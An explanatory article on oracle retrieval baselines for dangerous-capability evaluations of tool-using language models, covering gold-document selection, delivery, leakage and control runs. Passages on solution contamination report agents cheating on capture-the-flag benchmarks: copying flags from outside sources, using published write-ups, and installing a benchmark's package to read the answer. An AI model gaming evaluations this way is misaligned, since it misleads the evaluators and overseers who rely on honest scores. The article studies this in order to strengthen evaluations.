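# Oracle retrieval baselines in dangerous-capability evaluations of tool-using language models

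## What an oracle retrieval baseline measures

An oracle retrieval baseline is a language model's test result when it doesn't have to search for information. For each task, evaluators choose in advance the documents they judge sufficient to solve it, called gold documents, and give them to the model. Any remaining errors are therefore not due to poor search. Researchers in question answering and automatic programming use this kind of test mostly to learn whether a weak system needs a better search engine or a better model. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use it to learn how well a model could do if its search never failed.

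### The evaluation and the agent

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a pathogen. The result informs decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats the capability threshold, the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, as central to that decision, and argues that evaluators should agree on it while they design the test, before they see the scores. A score alone settles little because "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability", as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it. Evaluators also have to name the harmful outcome, the actor who might cause it, what that actor already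 has, and which bottleneck the model removes.

Many of the systems under test are agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a search engine or a command line. The model writes an action, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next action. This software is called the scaffold, and it supplies the tools, memory, instructions and limits.

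As a harmless example, suppose an agent has to repair a script that should start a calendar program as though today were 29 February 2024. The script crashes because it passes the wrong arguments to faketime, a small command that Linux users can install to run another program under a false date. The command is obscure, so the model may not remember how it works, but the manual page gives the correct form. *DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark built from similar material. It contains 9,187 pairs of a plain-English request and a shell command, along with about 400,000 paragraphs that the model can draw on from the manuals of 1,879 commands, including faketime.

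### How a retriever picks documents

The agent's search tool uses a retriever, software that scores the documents in a collection (the corpus) against a query and returns the few that score highest.

The classic retrieval method is keyword matching, and its standard formula is BM25. It gives documents higher scores for containing the query's words, with rare words counting for more than common ones. A search for "faketime" brings up the right manual page immediately, but a search for "run a program as if it were another day" gives BM25 few useful words to match. Embedding retrievers can match texts that have similar meanings but share no words. They use a neural network to turn the query and each document into a long list of numbers, then rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's.

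The difference can be large. *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) compared ten retrievers on programming tasks, scoring ranking quality from 0 to 100. BM25 scored 100 on one set of tasks where the documents repeated the wording of the exercise. When the retriever had to find the right entry in library documentation, which is close to the faketime case, BM25 scored 5.2 and 6.7 on two sets of tasks. The best embedding models did better but still poorly, scoring 33.1 and 37.1.

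Live web search is the third option and the hardest to study. Researchers can't see how the search engine works, and the web keeps changing, so nobody can rerun last month's search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces live search with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult research questions. Human annotators verified which documents supported the answer to each question, so researchers can compare a real search with a perfect one.

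### Three conditions and the gaps between them

The comparison takes three runs over the same tasks, with the same model and the same marking.

In the closed-book condition, the model has no documents and no search. The name comes from *closed-book question answering*, a term that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced for answering from what a model has stored in its parameters. In the search condition, the agent has a real search tool and must find the faketime page itself. In the oracle condition, the agent gets the page whether or not it searches for it. The closed-book, search and oracle scores are the shares of tasks solved in each condition.

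Suppose a model attempts a hundred such repairs and solves 30 closed-book, 50 with search and 80 with the manual pages supplied. The retrieval gap is the oracle score minus the search score, here 30 points, and it estimates how much the score might rise with better search. The model fails the remaining 20 repairs even with the manual pages, so better search would not fix those failures.

Why bother with the closed-book run? Because without it nobody can tell how much the documents contributed. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the simplest case: two systems both score 0.60 with documents, but one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50. The same headline number describes a system that depends on its reading and a system that hardly needs it. Xia's remedy is to report what share of the available benefit the search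 recovers:

(search score − closed-book score) ÷ (oracle score − closed-book score)

For the hundred repairs, the ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. It is meaningless when the oracle score is no higher than the closed-book score. For example, when Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct library documentation for a set of data-science problems, its score fell from 52.7% to 51.2%. They suspect that strong models have already memorized the common libraries, in which case a manual for an everyday command wouldn't help such models either.

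Chen and colleagues show how uneven the split can be. They tested two models with two retrievers, then gave the models all the verified documents. The last two columns below are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Retriever | Search score | Oracle score | Retrieval gap | Failures despite documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.58% | 93.49% | 78.91 points | 6.51% |
| GPT-4.1 | Embeddings | 35.42% | 93.49% | 58.07 points | 6.51% |
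| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.49% | 83.25% | 79.76 points | 16.75% |
| Qwen3-32B | Embeddings | 10.36% | 83.25% | 72.89 points | 16.75% |

Both models are from 2025, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but is no guide to current systems. GPT-4.1 leads by 25 points with the embedding retriever and by 10 when the documents are supplied, so most of the difference between the two models came from how well they searched. An evaluator who had seen only the search scores would have badly underestimated what the weaker model could do with the right documents.

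The gap also depends on the search tool. Replacing BM25 with embeddings cut it by more than 20 points for GPT-4.1, with no change to the model. Another factor is how much of each result the agent can read. In the search runs, the agent saw only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its search score rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, so part of what looks like bad retrieval came from the scaffold cutting pages short. Failures in the oracle condition can also have more than one cause. Human annotators checked every question that GPT-4.1 missed in that condition and attributed all the errors to faulty reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the documents were sometimes too long to fit, which accounts for 50 questions, or 6 of the 16.75 points it lost.

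On other tasks, most of the shortfall comes from something other than retrieval. The questions in *MoNaCo* (2025) each draw on dozens of Wikipedia pages. When given all the relevant pages, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B gained about 10 points over their closed-book scores but still reached only 58.7% on F1, which combines the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are listed. Both models did worse with BM25 results than with no documents, even though they were instructed to ignore irrelevant ones. Poor retrieval can therefore push a model below its closed-book score.

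### Two meanings of "oracle"

In computing, an oracle is an imagined source that always has the right answer. Oracle retrieval is an imagined search that always returns the right documents. The term came into use in question answering and in code repair, where *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early papers to use it.

Papers use "oracle" for different things, so comparing published scores requires checking what each oracle supplied. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026), the oracle restricts the search to the right company filing or the right pages, but the retriever still has to find the passage. In *CoSearch* (2026), the oracle moves documents that contain the answer to the top of the agent's results at each step, but leaves the results unchanged if the retriever has found no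 such documents. Neither oracle guarantees that the model sees what it needs. A ceiling for risk purposes requires a strict oracle that always supplies the gold documents.

Software testers use "oracle" differently. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that a test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. If a function for spotting leap years returns "false" for 1900, the test oracle should mark that as correct, because 1900 was not a leap year. In the faketime task, oracle retrieval supplies the manual page, while the test oracle is the program that runs the repaired script and checks that the calendar shows 29 February 2024. The distinction matters because a model can fairly use the manual but may be cheating if it has access to the checking program.

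### Why risk assessors want an upper estimate

An ordinary test result is a lower bound on what an agent can do. If the agent repairs the script, it clearly can, but a failure shows only that it didn't in that run, with that prompt, scaffold and search tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

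Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's best performance, and it can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which differences in elicitation outweighed differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks. This complicates release decisions, because a release is hard to reverse and potential misusers will keep trying new tools after the evaluation ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that someone discovers a new technique after launch, revealing that the model was released without sufficient safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to use elicitation methods that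 minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could manage.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading every score as a lower bound and adding a safety margin. The assessor has to guess how wide that margin should be, but an oracle run replaces part of the guess with a measurement. If the agent repairs 50 scripts with today's search tool and 80 with the manual pages supplied, the assessor has a reason to plan for 80.

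The oracle run still uses one prompt, one scaffold and one budget of attempts, so a cleverer set-up could beat it. METR (2024) calls it "hard to upper-bound what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling". Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all. If they are right, the oracle score is at most an upper *estimate* of what better search would achieve with other things held fixed.

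The oracle score may not even be an upper bound on what the same model could achieve with search. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) treats it as an empirical upper bound, but Xia warns that it is "not a guaranteed ceiling", since the chosen documents may leave out neighbouring text that helps. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) calls its oracle a "theoretical upper bound" but reports that a rival method won more than half of the comparisons against the oracle on one group of tasks. For the broken script, a forum post with a worked example might be more useful than the official manual page.

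The main concern about using the score to judge what deployed agents could do is that it overstates their ability. Giving the model the faketime page also tells it to look at faketime, a hint that a deployed agent doesn't get. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect with Codex, an early programming model. Given only the name of the right command, Codex went from 8.94% to 22.44% exact matches, partly because the name is itself part of the answer. Adding retrieved manual text raised this to 32.43%. A deployed agent may also face a task for which no helpful document exists, such as exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw not yet publicly known. A one-day vulnerability, by contrast, has been publicly described but not patched everywhere.

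## Choosing the documents the oracle supplies

An oracle score depends heavily on which documents the evaluators choose. A model given a general book on Linux may still fail to repair the calendar script, while a model given the corrected line only has to copy it. Both runs are legitimate, but they measure different things, and evaluators should know which they want to measure before they collect documents.

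### Building the gold set

The evaluators first state the task as a result that someone can check. In this case, the calendar program must start and show 29 February 2024. They then list the facts that a solver would need but couldn't get from the task itself. For the script, those are the name of a command that sets a false date, the date format it accepts, and whether the date goes before or after the name of the program. The evaluators look for documents only after they have made this list, and they choose at least one for every fact on it. If they search by topic instead, they can easily end up with several pages about the faketime command that all leave out the date format.

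For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had to find supporting documents for 1,266 existing questions and answers. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to search the web and fill in a table matching every clue in the question to a web page and a passage. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and another 137 had at least one page that the researchers couldn't download. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the exact words that supported each clue, and judged separately whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. Where the evidence fell short, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. After these checks, 830 questions remained.

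Chen and colleagues lost about a third of the questions while assembling their documents, some for purely technical reasons. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tasks that drop out may be the ones on which little has been published. Evaluators should record how many tasks they lost and why, because their oracle score covers only the tasks they could document. Evaluators who borrow a published set should also check what its labels mean. An oracle needs to supply the full supporting set, which Chen and colleagues call "evidence documents" (6.1 per question on average). They reserve "gold" for the documents that contain the final answer (2.9 per question on average).

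Evaluators can check a set of documents against the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls a set sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge 115 difficult cases that people had already labelled. It was right 93% of the time without seeing the correct answers, while a simple check for whether the answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time.

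A second model can therefore do a cheap first check, though those cases were factual questions and the accuracy may not hold for long practical tasks. For such tasks, it is more convincing to have an expert attempt the task using only the documents. Whenever the expert needs a fact from memory, the evaluators add it to the list and find a document for it. They also need to check that the documents are correct, because a set can be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition and still lead to a wrong answer.

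Whether the model under test succeeds is poor evidence of whether the documents are sufficient, so running the model is not a good substitute for these checks. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the documents were insufficient, and that models also made mistakes when the documents were sufficient.

The last step is to record other sets of documents that would also work, such as a set with a forum post in place of the faketime manual page. The BrowseComp-Plus questions have more supporting documents than the original annotators collected. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents to the corpus. A model split the questions into clues and assessed the evidence, and four PhD students verified it. *CORE* (2026) describes another version, which pairs the questions with a separately built collection of 553 million web documents. That version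 keeps a question only if an automatic check, an independent agent and human reviewers all find support for every reasoning step. Evaluators who record only one set will count a search as a failure when the agent has found a different but equally good page. They may also have picked the set that is harder for the model to use.

### Descriptions that point to the wrong target

A document can be accurate and still describe the wrong thing. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from old flaws in open-source software. Its settings differ in how much information the agent gets. In the main one, the agent reads a description of a flaw and the program's source code, then has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. Each task also has a crash report, which the agent doesn't see in this setting. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of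 CyberGym Evaluation*, took the defect behind that report as the true target and checked whether the other materials matched it.

They labelled 338 tasks, or 22.4%, as inconsistent. In 110 of these, the description and the patch agreed but described a different defect from the target. Another 14 descriptions were misleading, for example because they named the wrong function, and 27 were so broad that they also fitted a second defect, which the repaired version still contained. The description was therefore a poor guide to the target in 151 tasks, a tenth of the benchmark. The other 187 inconsistent tasks had incomplete repairs or unrelated patches.

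Ding and Wu then examined one complete run by an agent using the model GLM-5.3. It passed 90.0% of the tasks in which they had found no inconsistency, but only 63.6% of the 110 whose description and patch didn't match. Some passes were doubtful because they appeared to come from some other defect. This was true of 28 of the 70 passes on mismatched tasks and 39 of the 1,052 on consistent ones. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, and nobody has independently validated the judgments about which defect each input triggered, so these differences only roughly indicate how much harm bad descriptions do.

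In an oracle run, a description of the wrong flaw can make a capable model fail, which makes the ceiling too low. Evaluators need evidence about the target that is independent of the document they are checking, such as the crash report in this case. They could also borrow much of Ding and Wu's procedure, in which a model assessed every task in two separate rounds and experts settled the 107 disagreements. Because a model can make the same mistake twice, reviewers who couldn't see the labels also rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds had agreed, which led to two corrections.

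### How much of the solution to give away

Even a correct and sufficient document can leave the model with a lot of work or hardly any. The table sets out the range.

| Document | For the calendar script | In security testing | What the oracle score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reference | A Linux handbook | A catalogue of attack techniques | Performance with background knowledge at hand |
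| Topic guide | The faketime manual page | Notes on one class of flaw | Performance once search has found the right method |
| Description of the specific target | A bug report on this script | A public advisory on the flaw under test | Performance once someone has located the problem |
| Worked solution | The corrected line | A published solution to the same puzzle | Ability to follow a known solution |

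Each row defines a different ceiling, so a score that mixes rows is hard to interpret. The right row depends on the threat. Someone exploiting a one-day vulnerability can read the advisory and perhaps a worked solution, while someone looking for a zero-day has a topic guide at best.

Real systems use documents from across this range. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed language-model systems for penetration testing, the authorised simulation of attacks on computer systems. They sorted the outside knowledge these systems use into three kinds. Security standard knowledge covers textbooks and recognised catalogues of attack techniques, software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities. Payloads are detailed instructions for exploiting a particular type of flaw. Write-ups are full accounts of how someone solved a puzzle or broke into a practice machine.

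These kinds of document don't always fit a single row of the table, because a document's row depends on the task. A write-up of last year's puzzle is a worked solution for that puzzle but only a topic guide for this year's. A catalogue of vulnerabilities is a general reference, but its entry on the flaw under test describes the specific target. Evaluators therefore have to classify each document for each task.

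Supplying more documents won't necessarily raise the oracle score. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems, three improved substantially, one from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90, mainly because the retrieved material hadn't fit the target and had led the agent to try the wrong kind of attack. An oracle avoids the worst of this because people choose the documents, but evaluators who add extra documents to a gold set to be safe may still lower the score. Peng and colleagues also found that in about 57% of their runs on a known vulnerability, the agent identified the right catalogue entry but couldn't build a working attack. In those runs, a worked solution might have been much more useful than a description of the target.

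In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a worked solution helps models solve capture-the-flag puzzles, security exercises in which the solver has to recover a hidden string called a flag. They assembled 658 puzzles, collected 8,361 published write-ups and removed the flags from the write-ups. They then put a matching write-up in the prompt and told the model to use its strategy as inspiration without referring to it directly. The average number of puzzles solved across six models rose from 168 (26%) to 217 (33%).

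The average model still failed on 441 puzzles with the oracle, mainly because it had no solutions for most of them. Zhuo and colleagues found matching write-ups for only 150 puzzles, so nothing changed for the other 508. At least 291 of the 441 failures must have been on puzzles without a write-up, and the averages don't rule out that all of them were. Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, is the only one whose total proves that it failed on some puzzles with a write-up. It failed on about 519 puzzles, so at least 11 of those must have had one.

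Those remaining failures may have occurred because the agent had only 40 turns, because the write-up was picked at random when several matched, or because carrying out a solution is harder than reading one. Zhuo and colleagues wanted successful runs to use as training data, so partial coverage was enough for them. It isn't enough for estimating a ceiling, because a strict oracle has to supply documents for every task it counts. An evaluator would therefore want the score on the 150 puzzles with write-ups.

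### What the assumed actor could have read

A gold set for risk purposes also needs an availability rule that admits a document only if it was public, or within the assumed actor's reach, at the assumed date. Suppose a company announces a software flaw on 1 March and a researcher publishes a full analysis on 1 June. An evaluation of what attackers could do in the first week has to leave the analysis out, but an evaluation of a model that will stay on sale for a year should probably include it. Availability also depends on the actor, since a well-funded group can buy access to specialist databases or hire someone with unpublished notes, and a lone amateur usually can't.

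Evaluators can't enforce the date with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), researchers used date filters to search for pages from before the outcomes of forecasting questions that had already been resolved. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of 393 questions, and the answer itself for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55% of 389 questions. Some pages had changed since their original date, some had links to newer stories, and some had unreliable dates. The leaks also made a model's forecasts look much better, lowering their Brier score, a standard measure of error, from 0.24 to 0.10.

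The researchers recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages. Checking the content also helps. In *OracleProto* (2026), researchers screened search results for later facts, then had a model audit 10,000 of the results that passed. The model flagged 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all of those and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 that it had not flagged. For a gold set of a few hundred documents, people can read every page. They should save each document as it stood on the assumed date, because a manual page or advisory may have since gained the detail that the task tests.

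### Documents derived from the answer

Suppose an evaluator reads the reference solution, decides that the available manuals are unclear, and writes a background note. The note will contain exactly the facts the task needs, probably in the right order, so a model that succeeds with it has shown that it can follow instructions. The score overstates what better search could achieve, because no search could have returned a note that the evaluator wrote for the task.

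A useful test is whether the document would exist in the same words if nobody had written the task. The faketime manual passes, but a published solution to a puzzle fails, so it belongs only in a run that the evaluators have labelled "worked-solution". It is still reasonable to use the answer to find documents for an oracle that stands in for perfect search, as Chen and colleagues did when they showed o3 the answers so that it could locate supporting pages.

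Leakage categories designed for ordinary search need some adjustment for oracle runs. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels: search results whose URLs reveal the benchmark's name or the question number, source passages used to write the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. A source passage is a shortcut for an agent that is supposed to piece the answer together independently, but it may be the most natural gold document in an oracle run.

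Leakage can also distort the search score that evaluators compare with the oracle score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating and found that at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, contained a success that came from cheating. It identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it had tested. The UK's AI Security Institute has also observed models searching the internet for solutions during cyber evaluations, CyberScoop reported.

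The problem can be much larger. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent, and its success rate on 180 puzzles from competitions held between 2017 and 2023 rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 cases and used a published write-up in 8. On one puzzle, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag there. If the oracle in such a comparison supplied only manuals, the search score could easily exceed the oracle score, because the agent would have found better documents than the oracle supplied.

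Lee and colleagues tried telling the agent not to reuse known solutions. They tested the original agent, without the added search tool, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 puzzles each. They added the instruction "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and told the agent to rely on its own reasoning. Across both models, the number of puzzles solved fell from 49 to 35 of 360. They conclude that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

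That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how large the part is. Taken literally, the instruction rules out everything the model learned in training, including how a common cipher works, so an obedient agent might fail because it couldn't use legitimate knowledge. An agent that ignored the instruction would keep using remembered solutions, and the drop would be too small. Chance may also explain some of the difference. A rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent puts it at about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. A prompt-only intervention can show that the score changes with the instruction, but explaining the change requires other evidence.

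For stronger control, evaluators can block known solution pages, remove packages that contain the answers, and read the logs afterwards. They can also use new puzzles. When Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions, where no solutions were available yet, the success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older puzzles. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from leaked solutions and how much from difficulty. Because nobody has yet written about the specific target of a new puzzle, the oracle's gold set can contain only general references and topic guides.

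### Handling hazardous documents

Unlike Chen and colleagues, evaluators who test for help with pathogens or serious cyberattacks can't publish their whole corpus, even if every document in it is already public. A corpus that lists the facts a harmful task requires, with a verified source for each, is itself a guide to the task, and it is more dangerous the more thorough it is.

Evaluators can avoid creating a dangerous collection of documents by using a proxy task, which replaces the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. Examples include a laboratory method applied to a safe organism, or a flaw planted in a program written only for the test. The evaluators then have to argue that the proxy is about as difficult as the real task and, for an oracle run, about as well documented. If the harmless method has clear manuals and the dangerous one has only scattered hints,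 the proxy will give too high a ceiling for performance on the real task.

Where no good proxy exists, evaluators need to keep the documents on an isolated machine, limit access to a short list of people, and record who opens what. The logs of the test runs need the same protection, since models often quote the documents they are given. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the documents leave the evaluators' machine with every prompt. The evaluators and the developer should agree beforehand who can read the documents, how long the developer keeps them, and that the developer won't train later models on them.

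Evaluators can publicly describe the document set by category. They can state how many documents it contains at each level of the range, whether these are textbooks, journal articles or advisories, what date and actor they assumed, and who checked that the documents were sufficient. They should leave out the titles, because a title is often enough to find a document, and a full list would let a reader rebuild the set.

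Outsiders can't see the document set, so a trusted reviewer, such as a government institute, should inspect it where it is stored. The evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so the reviewer can later confirm that the set is the same. They should compute one hash over the whole set together with a secret random number, because with a separate hash for each document, anyone with a copy of a suspected paper could test whether it was in the set.

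## Running the comparison

Once the evaluators have chosen the gold documents, they need to decide how to give them to the agent. Each method removes a different amount of search work, so the choice affects the score.

### Delivering the gold documents

The simplest method is to put all the gold documents in the prompt before the agent starts. An agent repairing the calendar script then has the faketime manual page from its first step. The agent doesn't have to notice that it lacks information, think of a query or pick the right page from a list of results, so this method is the best one for estimating a ceiling on performance.

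Evaluators can also withhold the documents until the agent uses its search tool, then return them regardless of the query. Even a vague query such as "calendar shows wrong year" returns the faketime page. The agent still has to decide to search, however, and one that relies on a faulty memory of the command may never do so. Its run is then effectively closed-book, and evaluators should count such runs. If they want a strict oracle, they can have the scaffold supply the documents at a set step to any agent that hasn't searched by then.

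Moving passages that contain the answer to the top of real search results leaves the agent with much more of the work. In *CoSearch*, the retriever fetched 50 candidates for each query, the oracle moved the passages containing the answer to the top, and the agent saw the first five. The reordering happened during the run, so a better result at one step could lead to a better query at the next. The average score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.440 to 0.558 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

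Promotion only reorders the 50 candidates the retriever returns, so the agent still needs a query good enough to get the right passage among them. If it searches for "calendar shows wrong year" and the faketime page ranks 200th, promotion changes nothing. Matching on the answer also misses passages that help without stating it. One question in *CoSearch* is whether two films come from the same country, and the answer is "yes". When the agent looked up one of the films, none of the 50 candidates contained "yes", although the top ones identified the film as American.

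A related method restricts the search to the document or pages that contain the answer. Kobeissi and Langlais kept the model and prompt fixed and changed only which text the retriever searched. On 50 numerical questions about company filings, the model gave a matching figure for 26% when the search covered the right filing and 34% when it covered only the right pages. With their own trained retriever searching all the filings, the model reached 30%. That is only two questions more than with the search limited to the right filing, but it shows that limiting the search to the right document doesn't guarantee an upper bound on performance.

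| Delivery | What the agent still has to do | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt at the start | Read and use the documents | Performance with no search work |
| Through the search tool, whatever the query | Decide to search, then read and use the documents | Performance if every search succeeded |
| Promoted within real results | Decide to search, write a query that reaches the document, then read and use it | Performance with better ranking of what the retriever finds |
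| Search restricted to the right document | Write a query that finds the right passage, then read and use it | Performance once the agent knows where to look |

### Keeping everything else equal

The search and oracle runs need the same model version, scaffold, tools, number of attempts, and limits on tokens and time. Otherwise the retrieval gap includes the effect of whatever else changed. Unequal numbers of attempts can distort the gap the most. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Ten attempts with search could easily score higher than one attempt with the gold documents.

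*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber tests that government institutes from several countries ran on two open models. They gave each model ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed the prompts, tools, token limit or temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, one at a time. Higher temperatures made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other. Seah and colleagues advise trying out settings on a few representative tasks before the full evaluation. For an oracle comparison, evaluators should do this in every condition and then use the same settings in all of them, because settings tuned only on search runs would favour the search score.

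Unlike the other runs, the closed-book run has no search tool. When Seah and colleagues removed a tool but left it in the instructions, the agents sometimes still tried to call it. They usually found a workaround, but it took many more tokens. On InterCode, a set of 79 capture-the-flag puzzles, removing the tool for running Python scripts increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Evaluators should therefore delete search from the closed-book instructions as well as from the tools. In the oracle run, the agent should keep the search tool, so that the gold documents are the only difference from the search run.

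Supplied documents also take up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The window has to hold the instructions and the record of what the agent has done so far as well. The documents Chen and colleagues collected average 5,179 words, and each question has about six supporting documents, so a typical set would run to about 32,000 words, or roughly 42,000 tokens. Two of the agents tested in *T-Search* (2026) have an input limit of about 58,000 tokens, which would leave them only about 16,000 for everything else. By comparison, a search that returns five 512-token results uses fewer than 2,600 tokens.

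Token limits can penalise the oracle run in another way. Many scaffolds resend the whole history to the model at every step. If the limit counts each repeat, 42,000 tokens of documents use up 2.1 million tokens over 50 steps, most of the allowance in the joint exercise. Evaluators can exempt the supplied documents or set the limit high enough that it rarely matters. Seah and colleagues recommend setting it past the point where extra tokens add few successes. Their two models reached that point before 1 million tokens, though more capable models may need more. One model used up its tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, yet doubling the limit hardly improved its score. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the limit caused a failure just because the agent reached it.

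The search run should also show the agent as much of each document as the oracle run does. Chen and colleagues calculated that for 86.5% of their questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one document. For the other 13.5%, an agent that sees only the first 512 tokens can find every relevant document and still miss the answer. Evaluators can avoid this by letting the agent open full documents in the search run.

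### Control runs

Adding even irrelevant text can change how an agent behaves, so a higher oracle score doesn't prove that the content of the documents helped. To measure that effect, evaluators can repeat the oracle run with irrelevant text of equal length. For the calendar script, they could replace the faketime page with a manual page for an image editor, cut or extended to the same length.

In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) ran a similar control on a file-finding task. They gave an agent a clue from real software work, such as an error report or a reviewer's comment, and asked it to select the files a programmer would need to read next. The agent could list folders, search, read files and submit a selection, using at most 16 tool calls. The conditions differed only in which files the agent received at the start.

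They scored each selection with F1, calculated here from precision (the share of selected files that are gold) and recall (the share of gold files that the agent selected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose there are two gold files and the agent selects three, only one of which is gold. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Selecting every file would give perfect recall but very low precision, so F1 would still be low.

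| Files supplied at the start | F1 | Change in F1 | Runs in which the agent saw a gold file | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3222 | – | 51% | 3.71 |
| Random files, none of them gold | 0.3437 | +0.0215 | 73% | 8.49 |
| Files found by keyword matching | 0.3981 | +0.0759 | 80% | 6.24 |
| Gold files | 0.6337 | +0.3115 | 100% | 4.18 |

The random files produced about 7% of the gain that the gold files did, so most of the improvement probably came from the gold files' contents. With the random files, the agent still made more than twice as many tool calls as it did with no files, and it came across a gold file more often. Perhaps seeing useless files prompted it to keep looking. On tasks where agents tend to stop too early, irrelevant text might account for much more of the oracle gain.

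These figures come from 45 cases with one run per condition, and the gain from random files could easily be chance. The random files improved the selection in 12 cases and worsened it in 15. Even the gold files worsened it in 8. The random files were also longer, averaging 2,428 tokens compared with 1,781 for the gold files. Qin and Xie stress that they measured only whether the agent selected the right files, because it couldn't repair the software.

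Another useful control mixes the gold documents with distractors, since a real search rarely returns only helpful pages. An agent that repairs the script when given only the faketime page might fail when that page is mixed with manuals for other date commands. To collect distractors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and ran those through Google, which gave an average of 76 unhelpful documents per question. Evaluators can draw on such a pool, check that none of the documents helps, and vary where the gold documents appear in the list. Distractors can lower the score or occasionally raise it, so evaluators should report both this run and the clean oracle run.

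Dangerous-capability evaluations also need a check for refusals. A model might attempt a biology question from memory but decline once the prompt contains a paper on a pathogen. The oracle score would then fall for a reason unrelated to ability. Evaluators should count refusals separately in each condition. If the oracle run has more refusals, they can ask the developer for a version of the model without refusal training or switch to a harmless proxy task. Dropping the refused tasks is risky because the remaining ones may be easier. If evaluators have to drop a task, they should drop it from every condition.

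Giving up has the same effect on the score as refusing, but evaluators should treat it as an elicitation problem and rerun the abandoned tasks, because an agent that gives up early might succeed with a better prompt. In the joint exercise, one model abandoned the task in about 40% of its failed runs and the other in fewer than 10%.

### Searching a frozen corpus

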